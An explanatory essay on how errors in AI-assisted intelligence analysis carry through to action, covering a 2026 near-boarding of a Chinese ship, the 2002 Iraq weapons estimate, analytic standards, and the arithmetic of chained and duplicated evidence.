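# How errors in AI-generated analysis carry through to automated action

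## The steps from analysis to action, and a false report about a Chinese ship

AI-generated analysis is any finding, summary or assessment that an AI model produces in whole or in part. Governments and companies now use a great deal of it, and the person or machine that acts on a finding is often not the one that made it. A chain of steps connects the two. Each step uses the output of the one before, and the last is an action, such as a payment, a change to a database or a military strike. An error early in the chain can reach the end uncorrected. It can also look more certain by then, because people and machines tend to pass on a conclusion without the reasons for doubting it.

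The problem is older than AI. One form, called layering, is building an assessment on earlier judgments without carrying forward their uncertainty. The 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons is a well-known example. AI models add to the problem because they can write fluent, well-formatted text that their sources do not support, and because they can do several steps at once, so that fewer people look at a finding before someone acts on it.

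In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an error in AI-assisted analysis almost led the US military to board a Chinese ship. CNN broke the story on 18 September. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes the alarm caused by an intelligence report, circulated across the US military, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, according to the extracts from CNN in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false"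 and said that it "almost started a war".

### From the manifest to the boarding party

The case has six steps: source, interpretation, write-up, circulation, decision and action. At each hand-off, one step's output becomes the next step's input, and the recipient usually has less information than the sender had.

The analyst entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of cargo aboard, into a chatbot. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that this intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii. A manifest records what somebody declared, which may differ from the actual cargo. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone in the chain had seen inside the hold.

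The chatbot interpreted the intelligence. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN as saying that it "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence in government holdings". Open-source intelligence is information that anyone can obtain, such as news or public shipping data; signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. The chatbot drew its conclusion about nuclear components from this combined material. The analyst could see the conclusion but not necessarily how the chatbot had reached it. Details from a public website and an intercept look alike unless the text gives a source for each, and it is not known whether this chatbot gave any sources.

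The analyst is also the only person in the accounts who certainly had both the question and the answer, and so had the best chance of catching the mistake easily. CNN's story, as other outlets relay it, does not explain why the analyst did not catch it. Defense One (2026) described Wharton research which found that people using large language models (the technology behind chatbots) spend less and less time scrutinising the results, and rely on the AI's judgment even when they know it is wrong. A Princeton paper described in the same article found that chatbots that flatter their users' views give them false confidence. Both findings concern chatbot users in general, so they make carelessness at this hand-off plausible but do not show that it occurred.

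The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Ynet notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. This seems right, and the format would mislead careful readers too. When only a trained person could write such a report, the finished document was some evidence that a trained person had spent time on the question. A model can produce the format in seconds whether or not anyone has done the analysis, and the reader can't tell from the page whether they did.

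This hand-off lost provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what was done to it on the way. A full record for the ship report would have shown the manifest data, the analyst's question, the chatbot's answer, the items the answer drew on, and the second use of AI. Nobody has published the report, so it may have contained some of this. But officials learned of the AI's part only when they "dug deeper", which suggests an ordinary reader would have missed it.

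Circulating the report added readers but no evidence about the ship's cargo, because everyone received the same document from the same analyst. Officers who have all read one report may still feel surer of its claim if they hear it again from each other. The readers were probably also some distance from the origin of the claim. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the information came from a Pacific command, while the ship was in the Middle East, where US Central Command is responsible for American forces.

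By the time of the decision, a commander would have had an alarming claim, in a trusted format, about a ship that could sail away. The commander would not have had the manifest or the chatbot's answer, or known how much the claim depended on either. The people carrying out the action had even less information, since a boarding party works from its orders and an aircraft's crew cannot judge a cargo from the air. But the action came in stages, and a pilot could still turn back before armed men were on the deck of a Chinese ship, which could not be undone. The officials took their closer look between those two stages.

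The published accounts do not establish why the officials looked. A routine review may take place before any boarding, in which case the military had a working gate, meaning a check at a hand-off that can stop, correct or flag an output before the next step uses it. That gate was badly placed, because it came after the aircraft had taken off. It is also possible that somebody had a hunch and the outcome was luck. People who cite the case as proof that human oversight works, or that it has failed, are assuming an answer.

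### Hallucinations, agents and two kinds of doubt

Commentators have mostly called the chatbot's mistake a hallucination, a statement by an AI model that its sources do not support. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes the technology publication Ars Technica using the term without reservation. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) reports on a letter in which three US senators wrote more cautiously of "potential AI-hallucination". Their caution is justified, because nobody outside the government can compare the answer with the material the chatbot had and so establish that it was a hallucination in the strict sense. If an intercepted message was itself misleading, a model could have summarised it faithfully and still been wrong about the ship. The senators' letter also cites reports about a US strike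 in Minab, Iran, where the problem was outdated data. Comparing an answer with its sources will expose a hallucination, but it will not correct errors in the sources themselves.

The chatbot in this case produced text, but people handled the later steps. It did not send the report to anyone or order an aircraft into the air. An AI agent is an AI model that can also take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The accounts do not make clear whether the chatbot searched the classified databases itself, which would be some of what an agent does, or worked on material that the analyst gave it. If agents had handled the later steps, the same false finding could have travelled further before a person had reason to doubt it.

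A reader of an intelligence report needs to know both the likelihood of a claim, which is how probable the analyst judges it to be, and the analytic confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgment are. The two are easily confused. Suppose two analysts each put the chance that a ship is carrying weapons components at 60 per cent. The first has records of a hundred earlier shipments by the same company on the same route, and inspectors found such components in sixty of them. The second has one ambiguous line on a manifest. Both analysts give the same likelihood, but the first can have much higher analytic confidence.

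New evidence can affect the two estimates very differently. If inspectors open one more shipment and find nothing, the first analyst's figure moves from 60 per cent to about 59 (60 out of 101). If somebody finds an innocent explanation for the ambiguous line, the second analyst's figure may fall almost to zero. A commander who hears only "60 per cent" cannot tell which analyst gave the figure, and so cannot tell whether to wait for more evidence. Waiting a few hours is well worth it if the figure is the second analyst's, but will probably change nothing if it is the first's. A commander who hears only that the ship *is* carrying components doesn't learn how likely that is or how confident the analyst is in the estimate.

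Stating a true finding too firmly is a different error from stating a false one. If the manifest had listed high-grade pumps, which both a nuclear programme and a water company could use, it would be true to say "The cargo includes equipment with a possible nuclear use." Saying "The cargo is for a nuclear weapons programme" would go beyond the evidence, even if it later turned out to be correct. A fact-checker who finds the pumps on the manifest may well pass the second sentence. To catch the error, the checker has to judge whether the evidence supports such strong wording, which is harder than checking whether an item is listed.

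Overstatement is hard to detect when the claim happens to be true. If the ship had carried weapons components, the boarding party would have found them, the report would have looked like a success, and probably no one would have asked how the analyst reached that conclusion. Overstatement shows up in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true, but measuring calibration takes many statements. A single miss is weak evidence of overstatement, since a perfectly calibrated analyst who says "90 per cent" will be wrong one time in ten.

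It is not entirely clear how to classify the ship report. The description "entirely false" puts it with the false statements, but Schuler notes that CNN could not determine what the vessel was carrying. The chatbot read too much into a real clue if the cargo was something like the pumps, and made something up if it was furniture.

### How firm the account is

This account comes from a single news organisation, CNN, and its four anonymous sources, and some details have more support than others. Judging by Slashdot's extracts from CNN's report, all four sources described the plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and one other said that aircraft were in the air. Only one source used the phrase "entirely false". Schuler reports that CNN asked the Pentagon and the Pacific command for comment and got no reply. The Straits Times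 reports that Central Command did not immediately respond to a later inquiry.

The chatbot has not been identified either. CNN could not establish whether it was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, so the answer might matter less than it seems. There are many candidates. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US military has used AI more in the Iran war than in any earlier conflict, including on signals intelligence. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology in classified systems. Senator Warren's office (2026) complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the announcement gave virtually no detail about the contracts. The accounts date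 the incident only to "spring", so it may have come before or after those agreements.

Retellings of the story do not make it more reliable, because they go back to the same four people. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, pointed out in the Guardian on 1 October that other major outlets had not verified CNN's report; Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) quotes the passage. The retellings have also introduced small errors. Ynet credits the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says an analyst discovered the problem, whereas CNN says officials did. Slashdot's later headline places the event in September, though it happened in the spring.

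The stakes also grew in the retelling. CNN wrote that an operation against a Chinese vessel "could have risked spiraling into an armed conflict". The later headline described a near miss with a world war, and *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) says the incident could have led to human extinction. All of these outcomes are possible, but a boarding would lead to nuclear war only after several further decisions by two governments, and none of the sources estimates the likelihood of any of them. Biddle's observation that the chatbot was under direct human supervision throughout is better supported.

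### No common standard for checking

According to Schuler, CNN also found that AI adoption across the military and the intelligence agencies is decentralised, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The Jerusalem Post reports that several US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards. A command that receives a report from another command therefore cannot assume that the sender checked the AI's work to the receiver's standard, or at all.

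Official policy calls for both traceability and rapid adoption of AI. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require military systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and "traceable" comes close to requiring provenance. In January 2026 Hegseth released an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" and promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". A memo announcing the strategy described giving AI models directly to three million civilian and military personnel, at all classification levels. The two policies are compatible on paper, but a traceability principle does little to help the reader of a report unless somebody has decided what the report must disclose, and CNN found no common rule for checking what the AI had written.

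Within days of CNN's story, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats on the committees that oversee intelligence and defence, wrote to Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, asking them to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. The senators wrote that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", but did not specify which check, at which hand-off, would achieve this. Their letter relies on public reports, so it does not independently confirm the incident. They also asked the inspectors to find out whether other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting have gone undisclosed. That cannot be determined from the ship case, which the public knows about only because four people talked to CNN.

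## How the 2002 Iraq estimate lost its doubts

The public knows far more about an older failure, because investigators with access to secret files published their findings. In October 2002, less than six months before the invasion of Iraq, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint paper meant to give their most authoritative judgment on a subject. They wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991.

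Two inquiries traced the errors towards their origin. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the estimate's judgments with the underlying intelligence reporting. The *Case Study* (2005) by the WMD Commission, a panel the President appointed, gives more detail on how the agencies handled their sources.

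### From a tanker truck to 500 tons

One fault the Senate committee found in the estimate was "layering", which meant building on earlier judgments without carrying their uncertainties forward. The committee considered building on earlier judgments legitimate in itself and often useful for connecting scattered facts. Its main example of layering was the estimate's claim about chemical weapons.

The raw reporting consisted of satellite images from the spring of 2002 that showed a tanker truck at a small, secured ammunition store in the al Musayyib barracks, with cargo trucks coming and going. Iraq had used such tanker trucks around chemical weapons before and during the 1991 Gulf War, so analysts took the truck as a possible sign that chemical weapons were present. The suspicion was reasonable, but there was an obvious innocent explanation. A State Department analyst told the committee's staff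 that such a vehicle could also serve as a water truck, and that conventional munitions need a fire-safety truck too.

Analysts then judged that the cargo trucks were moving chemical munitions. They reasoned, as a CIA analyst explained to the committee, that if Iraq was moving such munitions, it must have produced the agents to fill them. That doesn't follow, because the trucks could have been carrying old shells. UN inspectors had never accounted for some 550 artillery shells that Iraq had filled with mustard agent before the Gulf War, and had reported in 1998 that the mustard was still of the highest quality. The estimate nevertheless contained the judgment that Iraq had "begun renewed production of mustard, sarin, GF (cyclosarin), and VX". Nothing in the images pointed to those four agents. Analysts named them because Iraq had made them before and, they thought, still could.

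The last inference concerned the size of the stockpile, which earlier assessments had put at 100 metric tons or less. The estimate raised this to at least 100 and possibly as much as 500, "much of it added in the last year". The upper figure roughly matched what Iraq had held in 1991. The committee found no direct reporting of any increase, and analysts had raised the figure largely because of the suspected shipments. Readers would have seen renewed production, a larger stockpile and recent growth as separate findings, though all three depended heavily on how analysts interpreted a truck's presence at an ammunition store.

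The WMD Commission found that the United States had begun photographing suspect Iraqi sites much more often in March 2002, just when analysts began to notice more truck movements. The analysts also did not know about this change, though the people running the satellites could have told them. Al Musayyib had not been photographed regularly before then, so some of the apparent increase in Iraqi activity may have come from the more frequent photography. After the war, the government's imagery agency reexamined al Musayyib with the help of inspections and interviews, and concluded that the activity had been conventional maintenance and logistics.

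The agencies also gave the Senate committee seven reports that Iraq had resumed production, but analysts had not considered them highly reliable and told staff that the judgment did not rest on them. Some of the analysts' confidence came from reports about biological weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Reports of hidden biological weapons plants, overwhelmingly from one man, turned them away from that view, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

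### Curveball

"Curveball" was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and described vehicle-mounted factories for biological weapons. Germany's foreign intelligence service, which the commission's published text does not name, questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's human intelligence arm. That service circulated almost 100 reports among US agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. Curveball spoke in English and Arabic, his debriefers translated his words into their own language, and American officers translated the result back into English.

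Nobody along this route took full responsibility for finding out whether he was telling the truth. The Germans refused to let American officers question him. Defense HUMINT officials regarded their service as a "conduit" and left the analysts who read the reports to judge his credibility. The analysts could check whether his designs were technically feasible and whether the buildings he described existed. The results mostly encouraged them, although confirming that a building existed showed only that he knew about it.

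There were early warnings about Curveball. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA, the only American intelligence official to meet him before the war, found him badly hung over and speaking excellent English, although the Germans had said that he spoke none. In 2001 satellite images showed a wall across the path that his mobile factories supposedly used, but analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put it up temporarily to deceive them. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators.

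The official wording grew firmer anyway. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" Iraq had produced biological agents, but added that they could not confirm this. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In late September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production. Days later, in the estimate, the agencies expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons and attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources. The drafters described Curveball as "deemed credible", apparently meaning that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought they meant he was reliable.

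Around the time the estimate was published, a CIA division chief met a German representative and asked for access to Curveball. According to the division chief, the representative answered that Curveball was "crazy" and possibly a fabricator, and that the German service would deny having said so. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other sources for the claim. In December, one of his subordinates argued at a heated meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball, but the analyst who defended him prevailed. An aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, then wrote in a summary that Curveball had been judged credible after "an exhaustive review". Later in the summary, the aide mentioned the German doubts as a sign that the service might be "downgrading its own evaluation".

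The division chief says he then warned McLaughlin that Curveball could be a fabricator, and told Tenet on the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN Security Council that the German reporting had problems. McLaughlin told the commission he remembered no such meeting. Tenet confirmed that he had telephoned the division chief that evening, but said they had not discussed Curveball or his reporting. The WMD Commission could not fully reconcile the accounts, but it was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form. Although the claim had become stronger as people passed it upwards, the commission observed that the criticism "grew less pointed when expressed in writing" and as it rose through the ranks.

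Powell presented the claim about mobile factories to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, after he and his staff had spent days trying to remove weak material. The commission found no evidence that anyone had told him about the doubts. After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. He had also been outside Iraq in 1998 when, by his account, he witnessed a fatal accident at one of the plants. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and soon withdrew his reports.

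### One source by several routes

In circular reporting, information from one source reaches a reader by several routes and looks like corroboration. Allied intelligence services often share reports but conceal who supplied them, so two services can unknowingly rely on the same person and each take the other's report as support. The WMD Commission considered this sharing one reason Western services seemed so united about Iraq. At least one foreign service besides Germany's received Curveball's reporting.

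The same thing could happen inside a single government. Someone reading several CIA reports usually could not tell whether they came from several people or just one. The President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the agencies prepare each morning, made this worse because repeated articles on a topic looked like mounting evidence even when they all relied on one source. Officials could unintentionally strengthen that impression by asking follow-up questions, which the agencies often answered with more articles that other officials then read.

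The estimate cited "multiple sources" for the mobile factories. It had four, but Curveball had supplied about a hundred reports and the others one each. One of the others was a defector connected with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Defense HUMINT had declared him a fabricator in May 2002, but did not recall his report or attach the warning to it. His claim was back in use by July, and went into the estimate and then into Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the warning attended two of the meetings that prepared the speech, but did not realise that the information under discussion came from that defector.

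Even after the war, analysts briefly relied on circular evidence. When American forces and their allies found two suspicious trailers in Iraq, CIA analysts took them as evidence of the mobile programme. Curveball looked at photographs and said that some of the components resembled those he had described. The trailers then seemed to confirm his account, although he had helped to identify them. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

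### What the short version left out

The estimate was about 90 pages long and opened with a short list of key judgments, the part busy readers were most likely to read. The unqualified statement that Baghdad had chemical weapons appeared only in that list. In a comparable assessment two years earlier, the agencies had begun the corresponding sentence with "We believe". Several analysts told the Senate Intelligence Committee that "We judge" would have reflected their views better.

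The estimate's claims about drones show how a summary can hide disagreement as well as doubt. According to the key judgments, Iraq was developing a drone "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents". In the biological weapons section, the drafters admitted they had "no information linking" the current drones with that purpose. Air Force intelligence formally dissented because it judged that the aircraft were mainly for reconnaissance. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed with the Air Force but did not join its dissent, because the claim they would have opposed was not in the main text. A State Department analyst also agreed, and blamed the rushed process for his silence. Readers therefore saw only one agency object, although analysts at three or more agencies held the same view.

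Some of the caveats disappeared through ordinary editing. The WMD Commission found that the estimate's drafters were also preparing an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, at the White House's request. When they tried to make the two texts consistent, phrases such as "we assess" were lost from the key judgments. Those phrases had marked the sentences as inferences, though an editor could easily see them as padding.

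When the Senate report came out in July 2004, McLaughlin conceded that publishing the key judgments without "sufficient caveats and disclaimers" had been a significant error. In the same remarks, broadcast by PBS NewsHour, he said that the full text, which apparently not all readers had reviewed, set out the uncertainties and dissents much more fully. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports that McLaughlin said on CNN a few days later that anyone who read the whole document would find "ample material for serious debate".

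This defence is only partly convincing, because the drafters had not written down every doubt. A careful reader would have found the warning about drones and, on page 13, an admission that the agencies knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the Gulf War. But the same reader would have read that Curveball was "deemed credible" and that a table of confidence levels listed Iraq's possession of chemical and biological weapons under "high".

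Later papers could also omit dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau had called reports that Iraq was seeking African uranium "highly dubious". Kerr notes that some later documents, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration, left out this objection.

### Why the doubts disappeared

Weak collection is the easiest cause to establish. The CIA had no human sources in Iraq reporting on these weapons after UN inspectors left in 1998, so much of the case depended on evidence about a truck and an asylum seeker's claims. But having poor evidence did not force analysts to overstate it. The WMD Commission blamed them for failing to tell policymakers how little information they had, rather than for lacking it.

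Poor analytic method accounts for much of that failure, but on its own it would presumably have produced mistakes in both directions, and nearly all the mistakes pointed towards Iraq having weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee attributed the pattern to "group think", a shared presumption that Iraq had active programmes. Managers sent collectors to find out where the weapons were, without asking whether there were any. Analysts tended to treat sources who denied the programmes as liars or as people too junior to know. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found nothing, many analysts blamed Iraqi concealment. The presumption was understandable, because the agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and did not want to be fooled again. By 2002, however, analysts were treating even a lack of evidence as support for it.

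Haste probably mattered less. The agencies produced the estimate in under three weeks, with one all-day meeting to settle differences and no outside reviewers, but the commission concluded that the deadline had not substantially changed the judgments. A senior official told the Senate committee that outside experts would only have been an "amen chorus", a sign of how few people doubted the premise.

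Political pressure is the hardest explanation to test. Both inquiries reported no evidence that it had changed the weapons assessments, but they relied a good deal on what analysts told them, and an analyst who had given in to pressure might not admit it or even notice. Three Democratic senators on the committee argued that officials had pressed analysts through their public statements and by repeatedly asking for revisions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues from timing that the shift between the earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

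The CIA's work on Iraq's links with al-Qaeda counts against the simplest version of this theory. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reports that analysts had complained of pressure to find such links. The CIA official who handled their complaints spoke of repeated requests that became "something akin to badgering". Yet analysts resisted this open pressure, and the Senate committee thought the CIA had done well on the subject, finding contacts but no evidence of collaboration. On weapons, officials and analysts already believed much the same thing, so pressure would have met less resistance and left less evidence.

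The White House refused to give the Senate committee the President's Daily Briefs, and the committee left the administration's public statements to a second phase. The commission saw some of the briefs and found that they had the estimate's faults in a more extreme form, with headlines sometimes more alarming than the text. But its mandate did not cover how policymakers used what they read. *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the committee later found that several of the administration's claims had gone beyond the available intelligence. Some of the doubt therefore disappeared after the agencies had delivered their work. The estimate may not have shaped the administration's views much anyway. Kerr points out that Congress had requested it, and that before it was finished Vice President Dick Cheney was already stating that Iraq had weapons of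 mass destruction.

### Directive 203 and the other reforms

The first reforms addressed specific points where information passed from one group to another. By 2005 the CIA had begun describing its sources more fully, and agencies that supplied human reporting had to verify that any source used in a national estimate was reliable. Defense HUMINT began to reissue a fabricator's old reports with a warning attached. McLaughlin said that every estimate would now go through a "devil's advocate" review. The WMD Commission said the agencies still had no electronic way to trace which finished papers relied on which sources, so they could withdraw a bad report without finding every paper that relied on it.

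The broadest reform was Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. It requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain the uncertainty in their major judgments, and separate evidence from assumptions. They must also explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones and consider alternatives, which some do with structured techniques such as Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The revised version gives likelihood words fixed ranges, such as 55 to 80 per cent for "likely" and 80 to 95 per cent for "very likely". Analysts may not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

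These rules would have caught some of the failures of 2002. An analyst explaining why the stockpile estimate had risen from 100 tons to as much as 500 would have had to mention the suspected shipments. A proper description of the sources would have revealed that the claim about mobile factories depended on a man whom no American agency had been allowed to question. The rules would have done less about the shared presumption. Analysts who were sure that Iraq had chemical weapons could have followed the scale by writing "almost certainly" and still been just as wrong.

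It is hard for outsiders to tell whether analysts follow the directive, because agencies have to evaluate their own products against it but do so largely out of public view. We can't assume they do, since much of what it requires was already accepted practice in 2002, and the Iraq estimate still lost its doubts. Sherman Kent, a founder of the profession, had urged analysts in 1964 to distinguish knowledge from judgment and to signal how certain each judgment was, and the CIA's school for new analysts taught them to write with appropriate caveats. The 2026 ship report is a more recent bad sign, if the directive applied to it, because officials had to dig to discover that AI had helped produce it. But the report remains secret, and one document would reveal little about thousands of others.

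## How much confidence should survive a chain of inferences

Analysts can label every judgment correctly and still be too confident in the conclusion if they combine the judgments wrongly. Under Directive 203, "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. A conclusion that requires four independent claims to be true, each very likely, may be only 41 per cent likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Even if each claim is 95 per cent likely, the conclusion is only 81 per cent likely.

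### Four claims at 80 per cent

The report about the Chinese ship depended on at least four claims: the manifest was accurate, the chatbot had identified the cargo correctly, the cargo was suitable for nuclear work, and the buyer wanted it for weapons. If each claim were 80 per cent likely, a figure chosen only for illustration, an analyst who multiplied the probabilities would have 64 per cent confidence after two claims, 51 after three and 41 after four. An analyst who layered the claims, treating each as settled before moving to the next, would report 80 per cent, which is the figure for the last claim alone.

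The multiplication assumes that the claims are independent, so that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the others. If nobody knows how the claims are related, the probability of the conclusion could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. Imagine 100 ships for which the evidence looks the same, with each claim false for 20 of them. If it is the same 20 ships every time, all four claims hold for the other 80, and the conclusion is 80 per cent likely. It can't be higher than that, because a conclusion is never more likely than a claim it needs. If the four groups of 20 don't overlap, they rule out 80 ships, which is the most they can rule out, so the lower bound is 20 per cent. With a fifth claim at 80 per cent, the lower bound would be zero.

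The groups probably overlap a good deal, since claims in one report often share a source. If Curveball was lying about one mobile factory, he was probably lying about the next. If the groups do overlap this way, the true figure is above 41 per cent, but it is hard to say by how much.

Analysts can avoid this problem by stating each likelihood on the assumption that the earlier claims are true: "If the manifest is accurate, there is an 80 per cent chance that the chatbot identified the cargo correctly." If four claims are each given 80 per cent in this way, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent, however the claims are related. But whoever makes the fourth judgment has to know the first three, and the recipient of a finished report may not.

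### Counting one report three times

Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. Suppose one ship in ten on some route carries weapons components, so the odds that a given ship does are 1 to 9 before any report arrives. A report then arrives that is four times as likely to appear if the ship carries components as if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, which is 4 chances in 13, or about 31 per cent. The report is good evidence, but the ship still probably isn't carrying components, because so few ships do. Whether 31 per cent is enough to act on depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting.

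Suppose the same report arrives by three routes and the reader mistakes it for three independent reports. The reader multiplies the odds by 4 three times and gets 64 to 9, or 88 per cent. The second and third copies add no evidence, so the right answer is still 31 per cent. If three people had inspected the ship separately, 88 per cent would have been correct, even if their reports had used exactly the same words.

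However carefully someone reads two agreeing reports, they can't tell from the reports alone how much confidence the agreement justifies. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this with two reports, each 70 per cent reliable, that support a claim with a 50 per cent chance of being true beforehand. If the second report is a copy of the first, the claim is 70 per cent likely to be true; if the reports are independent, it is 84.5 per cent likely. A reader who sees only the reports has to give the same answer in both cases, so the answer will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them. Knowing where the reports came from would settle which case it is.

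Many reports fall between these extremes. If several analysts study one blurred photograph, a second opinion helps catch a misreading, but not a photograph of the wrong ship. Bara gives a formula for a simple case, in which *m* reports whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are worth *m* / (1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)) independent ones. In Bara's experiment, a small language model repeatedly read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. Even if the model's misreadings had been independent, the correlation would have been about 0.33, and 32 readings of one memo would have been worth about 2.9 independent reports. But the model tended to repeat the same mistake, which reduced that number to about 1.2. A method that treated the readings as 32 independent reports produced ranges that should have contained the true figure 95 per cent of the time but contained it 26 per cent of the time.

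Some AI models treat copies of a report as independent evidence, even with a warning. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two locally run models accepted far more false claims when the number of reports rose from one to three, and ignored a note that all the copies came from one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account.

Telling a model to count each source only once, to prevent double counting, can make it give agreeing reports too little weight. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated the combined value of three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65 per cent of the time. As the dependence between the reports rises from none to complete, their value falls from 3 independent reports to 1.7, 1.27 and finally 1. A claim that started at even odds should then be 86, 74, 69 or 65 per cent likely, respectively. When there is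 no dependence, counting the source once discards two independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 cases of this kind, and their answers became less accurate.

### Chains that correct errors

A pessimistic argument about AI also rests on multiplying probabilities. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attribute it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a model gets 100 tokens in a row right only about 37 per cent of the time, and this figure falls exponentially towards zero as the text gets longer. The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a chain. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that if each step is 99 per cent reliable, the chance that every step is right drops below half at step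 69.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, spell out what this calculation assumes: each step has the same accuracy regardless of what happened before, and the model never corrects a mistake. Without the second assumption the result is very different. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the next step corrects, and *n* the share of right outputs that it makes wrong. The share of wrong outputs after the next step, *e′*, consists of the old errors it missed and the new ones it introduced:

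*e′* = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*n*

Suppose each step in a chain corrects a share *c* of the wrong conclusions it receives and introduces errors into a share *n* of the correct ones. The share of conclusions that are wrong, *e*, stops changing when each step corrects as many errors as it introduces, so that *ec* = (1 − *e*)*n*. Solving for *e* gives *n*/(*n* + *c*). If *n* is 5 per cent and *c* is 30 per cent, *e* is 0.05/0.35, or about 14 per cent.

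| Steps | Wrong outputs if no errors are corrected | Wrong outputs if each step corrects 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 13% |
| 10 | 40% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% |
| 50 | 92% | 14% |

The middle column uses the same formula with *c* set to zero, so exponential decay is a special case of it. In the right-hand column, the distance from 14 per cent shrinks by about a third at every step, so the starting point soon stops mattering. A chain that begins with half its inputs wrong has an error rate below 15 per cent after ten steps, and one that begins with perfect inputs eventually rises to 14 per cent.

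*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent formula and tests it on eight models. The researchers asked each model a set of questions and then had it revise its answers five times. The two rates they measured in a single round predicted the later accuracy well, and final accuracy did not depend on initial accuracy. This is good evidence for the formula, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers repeated the question in every round, whereas a later step in a chain of reports may never see the original question or the evidence.

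The formula also treats all errors as equally easy to find. Spelling mistakes and impossible dates may be easy to find, but a plausible false number can pass every reader. The exponential model is right for errors that no later step can detect. If each step introduces such an error into 2.5 per cent of outputs, 72 per cent of outputs contain at least one after 50 steps, however well the chain corrects other errors.

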